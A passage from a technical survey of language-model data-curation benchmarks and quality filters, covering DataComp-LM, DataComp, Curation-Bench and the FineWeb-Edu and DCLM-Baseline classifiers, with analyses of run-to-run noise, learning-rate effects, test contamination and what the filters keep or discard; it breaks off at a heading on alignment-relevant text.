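|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 13.1 | 23.7 | 30.5 | 37.1 |
| Dolma | 13.6 | 25.8 | 31.5 | 38.2 |
| RedPajama | 15.4 | 25.7 | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 15.1 | 25.1 | 33.2 | 39.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 18.3 | 26.6 | – | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 18.0 | 30.2 | 37.1 | 44.8 |

Between 1B-1x and 7B-1x, Pearson's r for these six datasets is 0.92, close to the published values. Spearman's coefficient, which uses only their rank order, is 0.66. Without DCLM-Baseline, Pearson's r drops to 0.45. RefinedWeb rises from fifth at 1B-1x to second at 7B-1x. FineWeb-Edu is slightly ahead of DCLM-Baseline at the smallest scale but six points behind it at 7B-1x.

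With only six corpora, chance could account for some of the swaps, but the pattern makes sense. Runs at the 1B-1x scale are large enough to identify a corpus that is much better than the others, which is what the benchmark's makers wanted. They are much less reliable for ranking corpora that score within two or three points of each other at full size. Corpora that differ in only a few per cent of their text are likely to be that close, so a small run that shows little or no difference between them is weak evidence about a 7B model.

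### Are gains from data independent of the settings?

Li and colleagues trained models on three corpora under five combinations of settings. The corpora ranked in the same order each time, but the gaps between them changed. At the default settings, DCLM-Baseline beat RedPajama by 4.5 points on Core, and RedPajama beat C4 by 2.0. At a tenth of the default learning rate, the gaps shrank to 3.3 and 0.9.

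Li and colleagues conclude that gains from better data and better settings are largely independent and "stack". Their test at 7B-1x, with and without the quality filter, allows a check:

| Change from the starting point | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Better settings only | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Quality filter only | +2.7 | +3.8 |
| Sum of the two | +4.1 | +3.9 |
| Both together | +5.8 | +12.9 |

Each change made the other more effective, especially on MMLU. If the gains were independent, the last two rows would match. The changes probably interact because the unfiltered models scored about 25 per cent on MMLU, the same as guessing, and small improvements don't raise the score until a model can do better than that.

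The ranking of corpora can also change with the training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on the DCLM corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version, using three seeds and two learning rates typical for a model of this size. The original corpus gave the better model at the lower rate, but the stricter version did at the slightly higher one, as measured by both loss on text from The Pile and average score on five tests. They suspect that text with many near-duplicates does better with lower learning rates. DCLM-Baseline has many near-duplicates. Li and colleagues removed duplicates in 100 separate portions, and they report that a single pass over the whole corpus with MinHash, the hashing method that FineWeb also uses, would delete 85 per cent of its documents.

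Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified model of a single training step. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss on the training text, v the gradient of the loss on the validation text, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The validation loss then changes by approximately

−η(v · g) + ½η²(gᵀHg).

The first term measures how far the training text moves the model in a direction that also lowers the loss on the validation text. The second measures how much overshooting reduces that gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v · g is 3 for corpus A and 2 for corpus B, and that gᵀHg is 4 for A and 1 for B. At η = 0.1, A lowers the loss more, by 0.28 compared with 0.195 for B. But at η = 1, B lowers it more, by 1.5 compared with 1.0 for A.

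Wang and colleagues want to rank corpora by the best result each can reach after tuning, because developers tune their settings to the data they have chosen. They tested 23 data recipes on a 125-million-parameter model and compared the ranking with that of a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each recipe. When they trained the small model at a commonly used learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the two rankings disagreed badly, but at 10⁻⁵ the rank correlation rose above 0.95. They also prove a version of this result for random-feature models, a much simpler kind of network.

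This looks like a fix that takes little extra compute when comparing loss. It is probably less useful for testing behaviour, since a small model trained with such tiny steps learns little and would answer most questions about its behaviour at random. Training both arms at two ordinary learning rates would take twice the compute, but it would at least show whether a difference between the arms holds at both rates.

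The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because a moderate change in settings can reverse a small difference between corpora without reversing a large one. Li and colleagues compared three corpora of clearly different quality, while Wang and colleagues found their reversal between two versions of the same corpus.

### Leaked test questions

A corpus could also score higher because it contains the test questions. Li and colleagues did not remove test questions from DCLM-Pool, but they published tools for finding them and ask entrants to report what they find.

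DataComp-LM checked its own corpus for questions from two tests, MMLU and HellaSwag; in the latter, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. It flagged every page that contained a question together with at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching strings and trained a new model at 7B-2x. For MMLU it searched only for the last sentence of each question, which catches more copies but also flags many uncontaminated pages. Accuracy rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 per cent on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 per cent on HellaSwag.

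The search for MMLU questions flagged 0.007 per cent of the documents in DCLM-Baseline, against 0.009 per cent in a sample of FineWeb-Edu and 0.001 per cent in a sample of Dolma. In a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, 0.007 per cent is still about 220,000 pages. The search would miss reworded questions, so it rules out verbatim copying as the main source of the gains but not every kind of leak.

In a second check that covered more of the tests, Li and colleagues looked for runs of ten or more tokens that the corpus shared with a test item. They called an item "dirty" if such runs covered over 80 per cent of it. Leaving out the dirty items hardly changed the model's scores. On BoolQ and SQuAD, two reading tests with many dirty items, the model did slightly better without them.

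### When extra sources help

People who build training sets often add Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to their web pages because they assume carefully written text improves a model. Li and colleagues tested this at the 1B-1x scale by replacing a third of the web text with RedPajama's text from these sources.

| Web text | Core, web only | Core, with extra sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
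| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web portion | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

The extra sources helped less as the web text got better, and they made results worse when added to DCLM-Baseline. Li and colleagues suspected that the problem was a lack of filtering, so they filtered the extra sources with the same classifier used for DCLM-Baseline and added them one at a time. Filtered arXiv papers lowered the score from 31.7 to 31.5, Wikipedia to 31.0, books to 30.6 and GitHub code to 30.0.

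The mixing result holds for one set of tests, so it doesn't show that Wikipedia or code is bad for language models in general. Core consists mostly of questions about general knowledge, common sense and reading, and has no programming test, so code displaces ordinary prose that would have improved the score more. A different set of tests might well have reversed the result. When Li and colleagues wanted a broadly useful model, they added code and mathematics to DCLM-Baseline. Any other finding from the contest that some data is "good" also depends on the tests used.

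### How much of this is noise?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did too little to measure variation between runs, but their tables allow a rough guess. DCLM-Baseline at 1B-1x scores 30.2 in the comparison of corpora, 31.1 in the first mixing experiment and 31.7 in the second. Different samples of the corpus, different seeds or small changes in its preparation could all contribute to this 1.5-point range. Mixing lowered the score by 1.2 points in the first experiment and by 0.2 to 1.7 points in the second, so most of the harm falls within the 1.5-point range.

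All five mixtures scored below their controls, which makes a real effect more likely. But four of them share one control, so a single lucky run of that control could explain most of the pattern. The gains of 1.4 to 2.2 points for the weaker corpora are somewhat less likely to be noise, and DCLM-Baseline's lead of at least 5 points over the other corpora at 7B-1x is much too large to be noise of this kind.

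The other limits come from how much compute the experiments needed. Li and colleagues estimate that the project used about 1.2 million H100 hours. They could test most design choices only one at a time, could not repeat all of them at the larger scales, and trained no model above 7 billion parameters. Nearly all their runs used a single tokeniser, GPT-NeoX, and they note that another might do better on mathematics or on languages other than English. They also focused on language understanding, so models trained on DCLM-Baseline alone are weaker at code and mathematics.

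DataComp-LM's best-known result, a 7B model that scores 64 per cent on MMLU, departs from the fixed recipe. After 2 trillion tokens, the team switched to a mix with 30 per cent mathematics and lowered the learning rate. They did this twice, for different lengths of time, averaged the weights of the two models, and trained the result further to handle longer texts. MMLU was about 52 per cent before the switch. Because the data and the learning rate changed together, the rise of roughly 12 points can't be credited to either alone.

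### DataComp-LM in 2026

It is unclear whether the contest still receives entries in 2026. The project describes its leaderboard as "updated regularly" with entries from the community, but the copy of that description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, is undated.

Researchers still use parts of DataComp-LM, for example in OLMo 2 and in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Li and colleagues also list Nemotron-CC, a large filtered crawl, and WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages by topic and format, among the projects that build on the benchmark or its methods.

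Wizwand's *Language Model Evaluation on DCLM Core*, a third-party table of results, lists scores from May 2026 for models such as "AIRAhybrid-B" and "Nemotron-H Approx." The names suggest that their developers were using the tests to compare architectures, whereas Li and colleagues designed them to compare training data.

The design also has successors. *DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with DataComp-LM, extends the series to models that take images as well as text. *DataPrep-Bench* instead tests how well language models themselves prepare training data, and criticises the earlier benchmarks for concentrating on traditional methods such as rule-based filtering and deduplication. Most of the baselines in DataComp-LM fit that description, but its rules also let entrants use a language model to rewrite the pool.

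None of these uses requires a working leaderboard. The pool, the code and the settings for each scale are public, so a researcher can train two models that differ only in their training text without entering the contest.

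## What do other benchmarks hold fixed, and can a fixed budget mislead?

Several other benchmarks score a dataset by training a standard model on it. They differ in the kind of model and in what participants may change. Most also fix the amount of training, and the amount chosen can determine which dataset scores best.

| Benchmark | What it fixes | What participants change | How it scores entries |
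|---|---|---|---|
| DataPerf (2023) | Small classifiers and their training | Which examples to train on, or which labels to repair first | Accuracy of the trained classifier |
| BabyLM (since 2023) | Amount of text: 10 or 100 million words | Model, training method and, in later rounds, the text | Tests of grammar and language understanding |
| DataComp (2023) | CLIP model, settings, number of image-caption pairs processed | Which pairs to keep | Average over 38 tasks |
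| Curation-Bench (June 2026) | Starting model, training recipe, number of examples | A program that builds the dataset, revised after each result | Best score in a session, plus a record of every attempt |
| DataComp-VLM (June 2026) | Training setup for a vision-language model | Filtering and mixing of 160 source datasets | Tests of the trained model |

### From DataPerf to DataComp-VLM

DataPerf, a set of challenges from the industry consortium MLCommons, applied the fixed-recipe idea to small image and speech classifiers. BabyLM does nearly the reverse. It limits entrants to roughly the amount of language a child encounters while growing up and ranks the models they train on it, so the ranking is of little use for judging the text alone.

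Gadre and colleagues introduced DataComp in 2023. At its smallest scale, entrants choose from a pool of 12.8 million image-caption pairs, and every model processes 12.8 million pairs in training, however many the entrant kept. An entrant who keeps a tenth of the pool therefore trains on each pair about ten times. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes one way to choose pairs, which is to sort the images into 100,000 clusters and keep those closest to ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs. ImageNet is also one of DataComp's 38 tests, so this method moves the training data towards the test data.

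DataComp distributes web addresses instead of images, so its pool shrinks as pages disappear. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports retrieving 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs. Kang, Li and colleagues, who built Curation-Bench, could retrieve only 8.77 million. The two groups used the same recipe, but their scores are not strictly comparable because their pools differed.

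EuroHPC JU, the body behind Europe's shared supercomputers, lists a grant of 82,500 node-hours for DataComp-VLM and a planned corpus of about 6 trillion tokens in its notice *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*. Farina and colleagues found that changing the mix of datasets improved models more than filtering did. In DataComp-LM, by contrast, extra sources made the best web corpus slightly worse. The difference may arise because vision-language tests probably cover more varied skills, which no single source teaches.

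### Curation-Bench

An entry on a leaderboard is a finished dataset, and readers can't tell how many others its makers tried first. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, hand the search to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, write programs and run commands. Their benchmark, Curation-Bench, keeps every attempt. Each one goes through five steps:

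1. The agent inspects the pool and the earlier results, then writes a data policy, meaning a script that selects, mixes or rewrites examples.
2. It runs the script to produce a dataset.
3. The harness, the software that runs the benchmark, checks the dataset's format and size and looks for leaked test questions.
4. The harness trains the starting model on the dataset and returns the scores on each test.
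5. It saves the script, the list of examples, the results of the checks, the training output, the scores and the agent's notes.

The agent can't change the training or the tests. In symbols, a policy π turns the pool D into a dataset, the procedure T trains the starting model M₀ on it, and the tests E give the score

S(π) = E(T(M₀, π(D))).

The leak check is lenient. It looks for exact copies of test items and for texts that share most of their eight-word sequences with one, but it blocks a dataset only if exact matches reach 10 per cent or near matches reach 20 per cent for any one test.

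In the main post-training experiment, the agent picks 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 conversations, most of them about images, to fine-tune the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model averages 28.8 on eight tests without fine-tuning and 37.1 after fine-tuning on the whole pool. Each agent's score below is its best of ten attempts in a session, averaged over sessions. ICONS is a published selection method.

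| Who chose the examples | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10,000 | 31.9 |
| ICONS | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| Claude Code, required to adapt published methods | 10,000 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 200,000 | 34.0 |
| ICONS | 100,000 | 34.5 |

So a general-purpose agent can match methods that specialists designed for the task. Kang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the agent beats published methods with a tenth of their data, but this is based on one session, which scored 34.9. Sessions under the same instructions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, and their average is below ICONS's score with 100,000 examples.

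Taking the best of ten attempts also raises a score by luck. The best of ten random subsets scored 32.5, which is 0.6 above the random average. Kang and colleagues compare their agents with that best subset, and Claude Code still leads by 1.2 points. But ICONS did not get ten attempts, and the agent's final score comes from the same tests that guide its search. Average scores kept rising when sessions ran to 50 attempts. Better policies would produce that rise, but so, to some extent, would having more chances to get a lucky score.

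To see how the agents searched, Kang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each saved attempt. With no guidance, Claude Code tried a new kind of policy in 27 per cent of its attempts, and 47 per cent were shallow adjustments, such as taking a few hundred more examples from one source. Offering it a list of strategies or summaries of papers hardly changed the scores. Requiring it to adapt a published method each time raised the share of new policies to 67 per cent and eliminated the shallow adjustments. Requiring it to cite concrete evidence for every attempt raised the share of attempts backed by evidence from 57 to 91 per cent, but lowered the average score to 32.9.

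Kang and colleagues also ran the agent on DataComp's smallest scale, where the model starts from random weights. The agent's filter scored 0.166, against 0.147 for DataComp's best published baseline and 0.134 for no filtering.

A record of attempts would be at least as useful in research on behaviour. If someone tries twenty blocklists and publishes the one that most reduces deception, that result may also be partly due to luck, and readers can only allow for this if they know about the other nineteen.

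### When more training reverses the result

DataComp provides an early example of a ranking that depends on the training budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), by Goyal, Maini and colleagues, applied a popular filter to DataComp's pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, keeping the 10% whose captions best matched their images. At DataComp's official budget of 128 million processed pairs, the filtered data beat the unfiltered pool by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over 18 tasks. At budgets above about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered pool was better.

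By that point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times. Goyal and colleagues assume that an example's usefulness falls by half after every τ repetitions, so after k repetitions it is (1/2)^(k/τ) of what it was. Good examples start out more useful but lose their usefulness sooner when there are few of them. Within a single filtering method, too, keeping only the top 10 to 20 per cent was best at 32 million pairs, while keeping 40 per cent did better at 640 million.

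The effect is probably weaker for language models, which are rarely trained on the same data more than three or four times. It still matters when strict filters force more repetition.

Rankings can also change without any repetition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss after n billion tokens is

- 2.50 + 2/√n on a curated dataset, and
- 2.40 + 3/√n on an uncurated one.

| Training tokens | Curated | Uncurated | Lower loss |
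|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.90 | 3.00 | Curated |
| 100 billion | 2.70 | 2.70 | Tie |
| 400 billion | 2.60 | 2.55 | Uncurated |
| No limit | 2.50 | 2.40 | Uncurated |

The model learns faster from the curated data, reaching a loss of 2.90 after 25 billion tokens, compared with 36 billion for the uncurated data. But the curated data lack something that the uncurated data have, and no amount of further training makes up for it. The curated dataset would win a contest at 25 billion tokens, but a developer who then trained on it for 400 billion tokens would get a worse model than with the uncurated data.

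DataComp-LM would not necessarily reveal such a swap, because most of its scales increase model size and token budget together. Only the two largest scales train the same size of model with different token budgets.

### Learning faster or ending better

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name the two effects in *Advancement or Acceleration?* (This is not the Wang group that studied learning rates.) Curation provides acceleration if the model reaches a given level of performance with less data, and advancement if the model would perform better even with unlimited data. A dataset can do both, but only advancement persists as the budget grows.

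Their main claim is that selecting data can improve a model only if the uncurated training data differs from the target, the text or task on which the model will be judged. With unlimited data, training finds the model with the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. If the target has the same distribution, that model also has the lowest possible loss on the target, so no other selection of data can improve on it. If the distributions differ, choosing data closer to the target may help.

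They work this out exactly for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Suppose the training labels follow one boundary and the target labels follow another, at an angle φ to the first. A perceptron trained on all the examples learns the training boundary and misclassifies a fraction φ/π of target cases. Discarding the examples whose labels conflict with the target moves the learned boundary halfway between the two, which cuts the error to φ/2π. At 30 degrees, the error falls from 16.7 to 8.3 per cent, and more data would not close that gap. When φ is zero, no selection does better than keeping every example.

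When two sources disagree, a perceptron has to compromise, but a large language model can often use context to distinguish the sources and learn both. The proportions of the sources may therefore affect a large model's end point less than they do in the theory.

To find out in advance whether there is a mismatch, the researchers train one model on uncurated data and compare its losses. In the simplest case their measure is

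Δ = |(L_target − L_train) − (R_target − R_train)|.

L is the trained model's loss, and R is the loss of a reference model that has not seen the training data. Subtracting R adjusts for some text being harder for any model to predict. A Δ well above the value for matched data suggests that curation could produce a lasting gain. A Δ near zero makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Their first experiments used SlimPajama, an open corpus with seven sources. They compared equal shares of each source with five methods of adjusting the shares, and ran everything five times. The table gives results for one method, TANDEM, which some of the same researchers developed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

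| Setting | Δ | 160M model: equal shares, TANDEM | 1.1B model: equal shares, TANDEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target matches training data | 0.076 | 19.71, 19.66 | 17.16, 17.05 |
| Only 300 million tokens available, so small sources repeat | 0.649 | 28.60, 26.02 | 28.14, 25.85 |
| Target is a source missing from training | 0.468 | 49.19, 40.24 | 40.03, 34.72 |

When the target matched the training data, none of the five methods clearly beat equal shares. One of them, RegMix, was ahead by 3.5 points of perplexity partway through training but lost its lead by the end. If training had stopped at that earlier point, RegMix would have ranked first. In the other two settings, all five methods finished ahead of equal shares.

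A second set of experiments continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on a selected 60 per cent of the text from web pages about mathematics. When the target was more of the same web text, the best selection method averaged 17.5 per cent on eight mathematics tests, compared with 17.2 for using all the text. When the target was a set of worked problems, the same method averaged 31.3. The tests were the same both times and consist largely of problems, so the higher score partly reflects a target that resembled the tests.

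These results fit the theory, but the evidence for advancement is weaker than the evidence for acceleration. RegMix's lead disappeared within the runs, but nobody can observe an end point with unlimited data, and the SlimPajama runs were short. Their published settings (40,000 steps of 8 sequences with 2,048 tokens each) come to about 655 million tokens, or four tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one, compared with 20 in DataComp-LM's standard runs. A gain that lasts to the end of such a short run might still disappear later.

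### Changes in behaviour that last

Faster learning is useful to someone who wants higher test scores, because it saves compute, but much less useful to someone who wants to change how a model behaves. Suppose one model's training data includes extra stories about honest AI systems, and after 30 billion tokens that model reports the failed backup more often than the control does. The stories may have taught it sooner what an AI assistant is and what a log is for, in which case the control could catch up with more training. Or the two models may have settled into different predictions of how an assistant acts. A single comparison at a fixed budget can't distinguish these explanations, and only the second would matter to a developer who trains for far longer.

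Ordinary web text doesn't match the target of an experimenter who wants assistants to be honest. By the argument of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, such a mismatch gives some reason to hope for a lasting gain, but it doesn't guarantee one. Their measure also compares losses on text, and a model can predict stories about honest assistants well without acting honestly itself.

If the end point depends on the proportions of the training data, an intervention must keep its share of the data as the budget grows. Five billion tokens of added stories are 1 per cent of a 500-billion-token run but only 0.03 per cent of a 15-trillion-token run. In this idealised theory, stories that appear once, early in training, would have no effect on the end point, because all later training pulls the model towards the ordinary text. Real training stops long before the end point, so early text may still have some effect.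 Post-training then adds new data with new objectives, and neither advancement nor acceleration predicts whether a difference between base models will survive it.

An experimenter can at least check whether a difference shrinks with more training. Training both arms for one, two and four times the standard budget takes seven times as much compute as training each once at the standard budget. At DataComp-LM's 1B-1x scale, the total is about 3,400 H100 hours, slightly less than one run at 7B-1x. Comparing checkpoints from one long run per arm takes less compute but is less reliable, because the learning rate is still high at an intermediate checkpoint and a model often changes noticeably as the rate falls.

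## What do the quality filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline keep and discard?

A quality filter is a small classifier that scores every page in a corpus, and the builders keep only the high-scoring pages. It usually runs after heuristic rules and blocklists have removed pages with obvious defects. The filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline each discard about nine-tenths of the text that reaches them, far more than most data interventions remove. The builders judged these filters by capability tests, so the filters' effect on text about AI, morality or honesty is incidental.

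### How FineWeb-Edu's filter works

Penedo and colleagues built the filter in four steps:

1. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, score 460,000 random pages from an early 2024 crawl for educational value, from 0 to 5.
2. They used 410,000 of these scores to train a linear regression on top of an embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers that represents its content. The embedding model itself stayed fixed.
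3. They checked the regression on the other 50,000 pages, treating Llama's scores as correct.
4. They ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number and kept the pages that scored 3 or more.

This left 1.3 trillion tokens, just under 9 per cent. The last step took 6,000 H100 hours, and running Llama on every page would have taken far more.

The instructions given to Llama define "educational" with a five-point scale. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains adverts, and a second for touching on matters relevant to education, even if it is disorganised. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas from school curricula. The last two go to pages that resemble a good textbook chapter for children. Penedo and colleagues aimed the scale at school level so that Llama wouldn't favour highly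 technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

None of the five criteria is about accuracy, so a clear, well-organised page of false history could presumably earn three points, while a good short story might earn none.

The regression reproduces Llama's scores imperfectly. At the threshold of 3, its F1 score was 82 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of kept pages that Llama would also have kept, with recall, the share of pages Llama would have kept that the regression kept too. If precision and recall are equal, about one kept page in six would have failed under Llama's own score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, point out that the embedding model takes in at most 512 tokens. A long page's score therefore probably depends on its opening.

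For models with 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens, using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised scores on MMLU from 33 to 37 per cent and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 per cent. Penedo and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 as the best compromise between tests of this kind and others such as HellaSwag, whose passages describe everyday scenes. The need for a compromise suggests that strict filtering removes text about ordinary life that helps models on some tests.

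### How DCLM-Baseline's filter works

Li and colleagues defined quality by example. They trained a fastText classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half negative. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, and from high-scoring posts on ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were a random sample of web pages from their reproduction of RefinedWeb. They then scored every page by how much it resembled the positive examples and kept the top 10 per cent.

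A fastText classifier of this kind gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a vector, averages the vectors over the page, and turns the average into a probability. With equal halves, an ideal classifier would give a page x the score

p(x) = P₊(x) / (P₊(x) + P₋(x)),

where P₊(x) is how common such text is among the positive examples and P₋(x) is how common it is on the web. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations make up 30 per cent of the positive set and 2 per cent of the web. They score 30/32, or 94 per cent. If news makes up 0.1 per cent of the positive set and 10 per cent of the web, it scores about 1 per cent, however well the journalists write. A low score therefore means that a page is unlike the chosen examples, which is not the same as being bad.

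Li and colleagues compared this filter with seven alternatives at the 1B-1x scale, including no quality filter at all.

| Filter | Pages it keeps | Core |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything that passes RefinedWeb's rules | 27.5 |
| PageRank | The 20% that other pages are most likely to link to | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | Pages that don't repeat the content of others | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Pages whose embeddings resemble good examples | 27.2 |
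| AskLLM | Pages that a language model calls helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Pages that a small model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages where the small model is confident about each word | 29.2 |
| fastText | Pages that resemble instructions and explanations | 30.2 |

DCLM-Baseline, which the fastText filter produced, scored 30.2 here and 31.1 in the first mixing experiment at the same scale. This 0.9-point difference is almost as large as fastText's lead over the next two filters, so the order of the best three is uncertain. FastText's 2.7-point gain over no filter is more likely to be real.

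The choice of positive examples mattered more. At 7B-1x, Li and colleagues kept the same type of classifier and changed either the positive examples or the share of pages that pass. OpenWebText2 is an open recreation of WebText.

| Positive examples | Share kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
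| OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Replacing Wikipedia with assistant-style answers raised Core by 5.3 points. Most people would call Wikipedia the better-written source, and Li and colleagues report that human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training pages. In this literature, "quality" means whatever raises the scores. Many of the tests are questions with answers, so a filter that selects question-and-answer text may do well partly because it makes the training text more like the tests in form. Li and colleagues' checks for leaked test questions don't address this, since a page can resemble a test without containing any of it.

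At the 7B-2x scale, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 48.9 on Core and 50.8 on MMLU, while one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 and 37.3. The two corpora also differ in their raw pages, text extraction and deduplication, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the filters.

### Style and subject

A filter that measured only educational value would make the same decision however a page presented its information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this on 100,000 random FineWeb pages. They instructed Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, an open-weight model, to rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article without changing the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

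All three classifiers gave the rewrites higher scores, with the FineWeb-Edu average rising from 1.19 to 1.49. The paper's abstract says the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision for about 7 per cent of the documents, but the results section gives 6 per cent for that classifier and over 7 per cent for one of the Nvidia classifiers. The 6 per cent figure is safer. Because so few documents pass in the first place, rewriting everything would increase the amount kept by about two-thirds, if pages pass at roughly the same rate as tokens.

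This is less clearly a defect. The instructions given to Llama call for coherent text with few adverts, and a rewrite that removes a page's clutter meets them better than the original did. Some of the rise may therefore be deserved, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had three annotators score each of 100 pages using the instructions given to Llama. The annotators' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the model behind the filter. But the researchers had picked pages where rewriting changed the classifier's score most, so the gap on random pages could well be smaller.

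A page's subject also affects its score. When the researchers sorted FineWeb into 26 domains and scored 20,000 pages from each, science scored among the highest, and a threshold of 3 or 4 clearly over-represented some domains. Rewriting the pages raised the average score in all 26. Penedo and colleagues found a similar slant when they grouped 50,000 pages from each corpus into topics. The filter increased the share of pages on education and on history, culture and politics, and reduced the share on business, finance and law, on film and theatre, and on travel and property.

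There is less evidence on how the DCLM filter treats different subjects. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of positive and negative examples and read the highest- and lowest-scoring pages. Many pages that scored 0 per cent were well-formed and read like news, such as one listing donations by fashion and cosmetics companies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many pages that scored 100 per cent were nonsense.

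Seo and colleagues suspect that the filter rejects good prose because its negative examples come from RefinedWeb, which contains plenty of good prose that the classifier learns to mark down. This agrees with the formula above. The nonsense probably scores highly for a different reason. A classifier that averages over words can give a top score to a page that just repeats a few strongly weighted ones. Seo and colleagues give examples of the filter rejecting sound news prose but don't report how often it does.

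Code provides a measured case of text that the positive examples may under-represent. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, compared the DCLM filter with a method that picks pages for their difference from those already chosen. They represent each page as an embedding z of length 1 and find the main directions in which the chosen pages vary. The page's score is then

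ℓ(z) = Σᵢ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ),

where zᵢ is the page's component along direction i, σᵢ² is the share of the chosen text that lies along that direction, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. A page wholly along the common one scores about 1.1 and a page along the rare one scores about 10, so the method picks the rare one.

They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of web text from each selection. Both selections kept 40 per cent of the pages. Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

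| Web text | Language tests, average | Code, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7 | 2.73 |
| DCLM filter | 50.2 | 2.67 |
| Chosen for diversity | 48.9 | 2.56 |

Ma and colleagues found that models trained on quality-filtered text predicted code better than models trained on random text, but worse than models trained on a more diverse selection. The gap with the diverse selection remained after they replaced 30 per cent of the mix with actual code. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the filter systematically excludes code. DCLM-Baseline keeps 10 per cent of its text, while their filter kept 40, so its gap could be wider. The filtered text did better than the diverse selection on the language tests, so those tests alone would not have revealed its weakness on code.

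### Which writing fits FineWeb-Edu worse

Penedo and colleagues also measured how well models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu predict text from many sources. If the FineWeb-Edu model has higher perplexity on a source, meaning it predicts that text worse, this suggests that the filter removed similar writing. The evidence is indirect because a model can learn a style from other sources, and nobody counted the pages removed.

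| Text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |
| Wikipedia, philosophy | 14.2 | 12.9 | −9% |
| Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites | 9.1 | 8.9 | −2% |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +8% |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +39% |
| Tweets, white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
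| Tweets, African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |

Training on FineWeb-Edu prepares a model well for papers and reference works, but badly for conversation and entertainment. The filter has no rule about dialect, but the gap between the two groups of tweets still widened, probably because little of the text that Llama rates as educational is informal. The C4 word list differs in that it removes text for containing particular words.

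Their analysis of identity terms is consistent with this. In samples of about 10 billion tokens from each corpus, they counted words for gender, religion and age, and the words that appeared in the same documents. "Man" was much more common than "woman", and "Christian" was more common than any other religious term they tested. In FineWeb, words for religions often appeared with the vocabulary of dating sites, as in "Jewish singles". These links were weaker in FineWeb-Edu, where "man" appeared with "war" and "king", and "woman" with "pregnancy", "cancer" and "mother". The filter seems to have replaced the associations of dating sites with those of history and health pages. The counts don't show whether it removed more pages by or about one group than another.

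### Text relevant to alignment

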